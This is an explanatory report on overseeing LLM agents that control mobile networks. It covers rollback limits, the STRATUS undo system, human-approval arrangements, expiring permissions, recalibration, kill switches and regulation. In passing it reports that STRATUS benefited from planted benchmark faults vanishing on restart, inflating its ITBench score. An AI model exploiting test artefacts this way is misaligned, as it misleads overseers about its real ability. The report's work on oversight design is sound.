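Rollback restores settings, but it doesn't undo changes in traffic, queues or other controllers' decisions. Suppose the factory's slice may use up to 20 PRBs in one cell and its traffic there needs 18. An agent lowers the quota to 15, and data starts to queue. After a minute, monitoring triggers a rollback. At the same moment, an energy controller puts a neighbouring cell to sleep, and some of the factory's robots move from it to the first cell. The slice now needs 21 PRBs there, so the restored quota of 20 is too small.

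| Time | Event | Quota | PRBs needed | Waiting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Agent lowers the quota | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| 60 s | Rollback; neighbouring cell goes to sleep | 20 | 21 | 180 |
| 120 s | No further change | 20 | 21 | 240 |

One unit of waiting data is the amount one PRB carries in a second. The slice is 3 PRBs short during the first minute, so 3 × 60 = 180 units build up. Because the neighbouring cell is asleep, the slice is still 1 PRB short after its quota is restored, and the queue keeps growing. If the cell had stayed awake, the restored quota would have left 2 PRBs to spare and cleared the queue in 90 seconds. Discarding old commands would empty the queue but not end the shortage.

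The system needs a new action. If the cell has enough spare capacity, raising the quota to 24 at 120 seconds would clear the queue in 80 seconds. Waking the neighbouring cell and moving the robots back would clear it in 120 seconds, plus the time the cell takes to wake. A monitor that only compared the current configuration with the old one would report a successful recovery and would not flag the need for either action.

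AT&T's outage is a real example of the same problem. Fierce Network's *FCC says this is what caused AT&T's big outage in February* reports that the operator took almost two hours to roll back the change, but at least 12 hours to restore full service. All the disconnected devices had to register again, which overwhelmed the registration systems.

### Undo for LLM agents

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, gave LLM agents that repair cloud services a way to undo their work. Separate agents detect a failure, diagnose it, carry out repairs and reverse unsuccessful ones. The system measures the severity of a failure as

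severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × SLA violations + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights w are positive. Before a repair, it records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the system calculates the severity again. If severity is no higher than before, the repair stays in place. Otherwise the system undoes it. In one example, a repair that lowers severity from 15 to 11 stays, while one that raises it to 30 triggers an undo, which brings it back to 15.

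Chen and colleagues call this rule *transactional no-regression*. They prove that severity after each completed or reversed repair never exceeds its initial value. The proof has three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- Each repair has a limited number of commands.

STRATUS uses a lock to prevent agents from changing the system at the same time. To make undo possible, it blocks actions it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues, who built STRATUS, acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult, particularly when an action affects outside systems.

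These assumptions are harder to satisfy in a mobile network. Several controllers may change the same cells, and as the factory example shows, undo can't restore earlier traffic. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 before ending at 9, and customers would experience that rise. The rule allows a repair to replace one SLA violation with another of equal weight, so the agent could restore the factory's service and violate the ambulance service's SLA instead.

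With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems (69.2%) in the AIOpsLab benchmark and nine of 18 (50.0%) in ITBench. The benchmarks' own agents solved 46.2% and 9.2%, respectively. The ITBench result may be too favourable, because in eight problems STRATUS took advantage of the planted fault disappearing when the affected component restarted, whereas many real faults would come back.

A further test on the 13 AIOpsLab problems separated the effect of undo from that of retrying:

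| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 s |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 s |

The sample is small, but the difference between three and nine is good evidence that undo helped this agent. However, retries made the agent slow, and more than 13 minutes is a long delay for the factory.

Newer models may depend less on undo to find a solution. In *AOI* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.9% of the AIOpsLab repair tasks with the benchmark's own agent, which has no undo mechanism. That figure doesn't show whether the failed repairs left the system worse off, the harm the no-regression rule is supposed to prevent.

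### A recovery path that needs the failed network

An undo command only helps if it can reach the equipment. Facebook (now Meta) lost that access in its October 2021 outage. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command to assess spare capacity and accidentally disconnected the backbone that links the company's data centres. An audit tool should have stopped the command but failed because of a bug (Facebook, 2021).

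A fallback then made the failure worse. Facebook's DNS servers stop announcing their addresses if they can't reach the data centres. This helps when one site has a fault, because users can turn to another. But with the whole backbone down, every site withdrew its addresses at once, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook even though the DNS servers still worked.

Engineers could not reach the data centres remotely, and the loss of DNS disabled many of the tools they normally used for repairs. According to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* (2021), technicians had to enter the buildings and restart systems by hand, and security procedures slowed their access. The company also could not switch everything back on at once, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have endangered equipment from electrical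 systems to caches.

An LLM agent could lose its recovery path in the same way. If the model runs in a remote data centre and reaches the base stations over the operator's own backbone, a backbone failure cuts off the agent, its measurements and its undo commands all at once. A rollback timer on each device avoids this dependence, but only for changes the device can reverse by itself. For other failures, the operator needs a separate management connection and tools that work without the main network, and it has to test them with that network switched off.

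## When should an agent be given more authority, and when should it lose it?

A tested recovery path lets an operator give an agent more freedom, because mistakes then cost less. But recovery is only one of four conditions that Zhang and colleagues set out. They argue that an agent's authority should grow only where:

- its actions rest on an accurate picture of the network
- software can check its decisions against explicit constraints
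- engineers can see the evidence behind each action
- the operator can recover when an assumption fails.

An agent that proposes raising the factory's share of PRBs would need current measurements from the cell, a program that adds up the promised shares, a record of the data and checks behind the proposal, and a way to reverse the change. Zhang and colleagues stress that rollback can't make up for poor knowledge of the network. An agent with stale measurements would probably repeat its mistake after every rollback. They don't specify how accurate that knowledge has to be or how fast recovery has to be, so each operator has to set its own thresholds.

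### What operators and suppliers ask for

NGMN argues that operators will accept Level 4 autonomy only once an AI has earned the trust they place in their best engineers. In its August 2026 report, it asks for a stable identity and a narrow role for each agent, with access that starts when a task needs it and expires on a timer. The agent must break an intent into specific technical actions and prove that it has permission for them. One filter checks requests before they reach the operator's policy rules, and another checks the resulting commands, since an LLM can hallucinate a command even after a sound decision.

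New agents would start under supervision and gain responsibility as their record improves. NGMN suggests scoring them on the accuracy of their decisions, the success rate of their changes and their false alarms. It acknowledges that the industry is still debating how to measure and certify trustworthiness.

An operator should grant an agent authority separately for each type of action, because a single score for all actions could easily be misleading. If an agent has restarted network software 3,000 times without a failure, its failure rate for restarts is probably below 1 in 1,000, but that record is no evidence that the agent can safely switch off cells.

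Executives at several operators also favour gradual steps. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet of Orange describes agents that first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within defined boundaries, and eventually coordinate work across the network. InfoCom's *NGMN* (2026) reports that Laurent Leboucher, Orange's chief technology officer and NGMN's chairman, wants guardrails and the option of human intervention, but expects operators to take controlled risks as they learn. In the same article, Guangyi Liu of China Mobile calls for shared test environments, and Luke Ibbetson of Vodafone says safe deployment requires appropriate human oversight.

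Suppliers emphasize limits on what agents can do more than human approval of each action. Nokia's Oguz Sunay wants human judgement "at the governance and approval layer, rather than at every routine decision", according to Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*. Samsung's Arjun Nanjundappa suggests limits such as restricting an agent to one slice, so that a bad repair can't spread. Ericsson's *Networks that reason and act* describes a system in which policy determines which repairs agents carry out and which go to an engineer. These companies sell network automation, so their preference for fewer approvals is weak evidence that fewer approvals are safe.

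### Three ways to involve engineers

An operator can require approval for every action (which NGMN calls "human in the loop"), require it only for exceptions ("human on the loop"), or let the agent act freely within preset limits. The table is based on an assumed review time of two minutes per change.

| Arrangement | Who approves a routine change | Review time per 1,000 changes | What safety depends on |
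|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | an engineer | 33 hours | engineers noticing wrong proposals |
| Approval by exception | nobody, unless a rule or the agent flags it | 1 hour 40 minutes if 5% are flagged | flagging the right cases |
| Action within preset limits | nobody, but a program blocks anything outside the limits | none | limits that cover the possible harm |

The value of having engineers review every action before approving it depends on how carefully they review. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. Under approval by exception, engineers review only the 50 proposals the system flags, which include five of the wrong ones. They catch 80% of those five, so four wrong proposals are stopped and six reach the network. If engineers reviewed all 1,000 proposals just as carefully, only two wrong ones would get through. But if the workload cut their detection rate to 40%,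 six would get through, the same number as under approval by exception, despite 31 extra hours of work.

Approval by exception also depends on who identifies the exceptions. Ericsson wants agents to contact a human when a situation exceeds their abilities. But the fine-tuned model Laya was confident enough to act on most of the questions it had misunderstood, so an agent's own judgement isn't a reliable way to identify exceptions. A fixed rule is safer, such as sending every change that affects the ambulance service to an engineer.

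Preset limits work best where a program can calculate them, as with transmit power and PRB shares. Only preset limits, of the three arrangements, suit decisions due within a second, because no engineer can respond that quickly. An operator can combine all three, for example by letting an agent adjust power within limits, flagging any unusual request to put a cell to sleep, and requiring approval for every change to a customer's guarantee.

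### An rApp that needs approval for every change

In *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN*, Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026) built an rApp whose LLM can't change the network's configuration. The LLM reads batches of events, requests logs and settings through restricted tools, and proposes a change. By default, it has at most five rounds to investigate. Separate software applies the change only after an engineer approves it, so the restriction doesn't rely on the LLM following an instruction.

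The researchers tested the rApp on a real radio network with two indoor cells. A robot dog streamed video while walking between the cells. The researchers had deliberately made the handover settings too sensitive, so the robot kept switching between cells and its video stuttered. The LLM found the cause and proposed that the robot switch only after the other cell's signal had been clearly stronger for a longer time. After an engineer approved the change, the video's frame rate was much steadier.

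The experiment consisted of one run with the rApp and one without, on a fault the researchers had planted. It shows that the approval process can work from start to finish, but not how much protection approval adds, because it didn't test whether an engineer would reject a bad proposal.

The paper also shows how hard a review can be. In its simplified example dialogue, the LLM recommends a signal offset of 4 dB, a further margin of 4 dB and a waiting time of 320 ms, but the description of the update the rApp applied lists 6, 4 and 3, without units. These numbers may be codes for physical values, or they may come from a different run. An engineer has to know what a waiting time of "3" means before approving it.

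There is little public evidence on how well engineers review LLM proposals for networks. NGMN identifies a gap in current standards on how engineers validate and override agents' decisions. An operator could measure how well its engineers catch errors by adding known ones to the proposals they review on a test system. If the engineers caught all of 60 planted errors, the operator could be 95% confident that their miss rate is below about 5%, but only for errors like the planted ones.

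### Why permission has to expire

Evidence that justified an agent's authority can become invalid even if the agent hasn't changed.

| Evidence | Example of an assumption | Change that can break it | What the operator must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a rule always holds | base stations apply settings as the model predicts | new base-station software | compare the model with the equipment |
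| Proof that settings converge | no other controller reacts to the changes | a new controller in a neighbouring cell | analyse the controllers together |
| Statistical calibration | new decisions resemble the labelled ones | new traffic patterns | recalibrate |
| Test record | the agent in use is the one tested | a new model version | repeat the tests |

NGMN's timers remove permissions that nobody needs any more, but they can't detect when an assumption stops holding. A ten-minute permission lasts too long if traffic surges after one minute, and renewing it is unnecessary work if nothing has changed. The operator therefore also has to monitor the assumptions.

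### A decision that expires before it runs

Belter and Głąbowski propose *dependency-aware assurance*, which links each decision to the conditions it relies on and checks it again when they change. They illustrate it with the energy controller that wants to switch off a carrier. With times added for illustration, the process would work as follows:

1. At 2:00:00 the energy controller proposes switching off the carrier. The proposal assumes that traffic will stay low, that the remaining capacity is sufficient and that no other controller needs the carrier. All three assumptions hold, so the assurance layer accepts the decision.
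2. At 2:00:20 another controller forecasts a surge in traffic and requests more capacity.
3. The assurance layer finds that the energy decision depends on the same carrier and checks it again. Its assumptions no longer hold.
4. The operator's rules put service ahead of energy saving. The assurance layer therefore lowers the carrier's power instead of switching it off, which keeps it available for the surge.

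If lowering the power weren't possible, the layer could delay or reject the decision. If the carrier were already off, the layer could switch it back on. Belter and Głąbowski express the test as

Valid(d, t) = State(t) satisfies α, and Dependencies(t) ≈ δ,

where α is the set of assumptions behind decision d, and δ is the set of resources, constraints and other controllers it depends on.

Finding the assumptions is the difficult part because an LLM's internal reasoning is hard to inspect. Belter and Głąbowski suggest combining four sources: the operator's rules, a snapshot of the network when the agent decided, methods that estimate which inputs influenced the decision, and records of when similar decisions worked. If the list of assumptions is incomplete, a decision would remain valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. Traffic changes constantly, so the operator would have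 to allow some variation to avoid cancelling nearly every decision, but allowing too much could mean missing the surge.

The check also has to fit within the control loop:

decision time + assurance time + enforcement time ≤ time limit of the loop.

If a controller has one second to act, and takes 700 ms to decide on a change and 100 ms to apply it, checking the change can take at most 200 ms. Belter and Głąbowski suggest doing only the essential checks before execution and running deeper analysis in the background.

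Belter and Głąbowski propose an architecture and a formal model but present no implementation or experiments, so nobody knows how often the method would miss an assumption or how long its checks would take. They also leave open how to resolve conflicts between equally important controllers. Even a working system could leave a short gap between the last check and the change, as in the AWS outage.

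### Recalibrating for new conditions

When traffic changes, the operator may be able to adjust an old calibration without collecting new labels. Suppose it has 100 labelled decisions. Of these, 80 concern moving devices and four are wrong (5%), while 20 concern stationary devices and four are wrong (20%). The overall error rate is 8%. At night the mix reverses, with 20% moving and 80% stationary devices, so the expected error rate rises to

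0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%.

The operator can calculate this from the old data by weighting each decision about a moving device by 0.25 and each decision about a stationary one by 4, but the estimate then depends mostly on 20 decisions.

In a real network, the operator may not know the right weights. *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating them from a description of the new conditions, such as the users' location and whether they are walking or driving. A model learns from data collected under several earlier conditions to recognise which condition a measurement came from. It then estimates how much more or less common each kind of measurement will be under the new conditions, without any data from those conditions.

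A test of weighted conformal prediction used real 5G data and an AI application that identifies the type of traffic. The calibration data came from users driving through a mix of areas, and the test data came from stationary users in a residential area. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its target for how often its set of answers should contain the right one, but the weighted version met it. With an allowed error of 10%, the weighted version's sets contained 1.26 traffic types on average, compared with 1.54 for a simpler method that allows for changed conditions by setting a stricter error limit.

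In a second test, the researchers predicted the choices of a simulated scheduling application and used those predictions to estimate packet delay. Ordinary conformal prediction always underestimated the delay. The weighted version gave ranges that contained the true delay when the allowed error was 10% or less. An operator relying on the ordinary method might therefore have given authority to a scheduler that was too slow.

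The method assumes that only the mix of situations changes, and that the right answer for any given measurement stays the same. New base-station software could break this assumption by changing the right action for a given signal reading, and the operator would then need new labels. The guarantee also weakens if the estimated weights are wrong. The experiments used conventional AI models, so they are only indirect evidence about LLM agents.

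### Retesting after an update

A new model version can invalidate a calibration even when the network stays the same, because it may assign different confidence to the same choices. The operator can often reuse the labels by running the new version on the stored cases and recalculating the threshold, but not if developers trained the new version on those cases.

Zhang and colleagues recommend retesting after any update that can affect behaviour, including changes to prompts, retrieved documents and workflows. The tests should confirm that existing procedures still work, the system blocks unsafe proposals, required checks run and records remain complete. They should also cover changed traffic and network layouts, and measure how long recovery takes. If an update fails these tests, the system should operate with less autonomy until developers have corrected and retested the update. Zhang and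 colleagues report no measurements of how well such tests predict failures on live networks.

In these tests, the operator needs to compare the old and new versions case by case, because the average score can stay the same even when an update breaks tasks that used to work. For example, if the old version fails 10 of 500 cases and the new version fails 10 different ones, both score 98%, but the update has broken 10 tasks. The operator also needs to repeat each case if the agent's output varies between runs.

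### Adapting and losing evidence

Frequent updates can help an agent keep up with traffic, but they leave less time to collect evidence about each version. An agent that acts once a minute takes 10,080 actions a week. If it is updated weekly and never fails, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 1 in 3,400 on each version's failure rate. With nightly updates, each version takes only 1,440 actions, and the bound rises to about 1 in 480. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about seven months without an update or a failure. With either schedule, the agent reaches its bound only when the tested version is about to be replaced.

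If an agent changes after every action, no two actions come from the same version. Earlier results may still be useful if each update is small, but the operator needs reason to believe that small updates can't cause large changes in behaviour. NGMN notes that an agent may no longer pass its original certification after it learns, and that the industry is still debating whether agents should modify themselves on live networks.

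But adaptation doesn't invalidate all evidence. xTRUCE's proof covers any proposal, so an operator could retrain the agent every night without weakening the guarantee on PRB limits, as long as xTRUCE and its model of the network stayed valid. OpenTwin adjusts its error range after every step by a fixed rule, and its proof covers those adjustments. Adaptation weakens evidence about the part that changes, such as how often the agent understands an intent correctly. It therefore makes sense to let agents adapt behind a fixed safety layer, and to freeze them between tests when no such layer can limit the harm.

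### Taking authority away

NGMN wants a kill switch that engineers can use at any time and that activates automatically when performance drops too far or an agent behaves erratically. The switch should shut the agent down in an orderly way, protecting the live network and saving the records, because an abrupt stop could leave a change half finished.

Removing part of an agent's authority is often enough. If an agent has misjudged several decisions about when to put cells to sleep, for example, the operator could let it keep adjusting power but only recommend when cells should sleep. A person or another system then has to take over the decisions the agent loses. If the agent made 1,000 changes a day and a person took two minutes to approve each one, the reviews would take about 33 hours a day. A simple conventional controller is a more realistic replacement, so the operator should keep one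 ready.

### Who pays when an agent breaks an SLA?

The operator would normally owe the factory any SLA penalty, because the contract is between those two companies. Using an AI agent doesn't change this unless the contract includes an exception. NGMN also holds operators accountable for every action their agents initiate.

The operator may be able to recover the money from a supplier. Nokia and Ericsson told Fierce Network that liability for an outage caused by AI would depend on how the system was deployed, the commercial agreements, the authority granted to the agent, the applicable law and the facts of the incident. If the penalty were €200,000 and the supplier's contract capped its liability at €50,000, the operator would bear at least €150,000. Both suppliers emphasise audit trails, which could help establish whether the cause was a faulty model, a bad policy or an engineer's approval.

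The suppliers reasonably insist that operators must stay in control, but this may also strengthen the case for holding operators liable. An operator should therefore settle who is liable before it widens an agent's authority, and check that the contract covers the supplier's model updates.

### Does the EU AI Act cover these controllers?

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) probably doesn't classify most network controllers as high-risk, the category with the strictest duties for permitted systems. Annex III includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. That infrastructure includes public mobile networks, because the Act's recitals refer to a list in the EU's 2022 directive on critical entities that covers their providers.

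But the controller also has to be a safety component. The recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Their examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An agent that allocates PRBs or puts cells to sleep performs an ordinary operating task, so it probably doesn't fit this description.

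A controller that protects the ambulance service's capacity is a harder case. The Act's general definition of a safety component also includes a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, and a lost emergency connection could do that. The operator would need legal advice on that use.

Under the original text of the Act, the duties for this category apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so operators should check the amended text for the date in force.

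The Act requires logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, and the people overseeing them must be made aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that result from continued learning are exempt if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Specifying changes in advance may be feasible for a controller that adjusts a few numbers within fixed ranges, but it would be much harder for an LLM agent that rewrites its own procedures.
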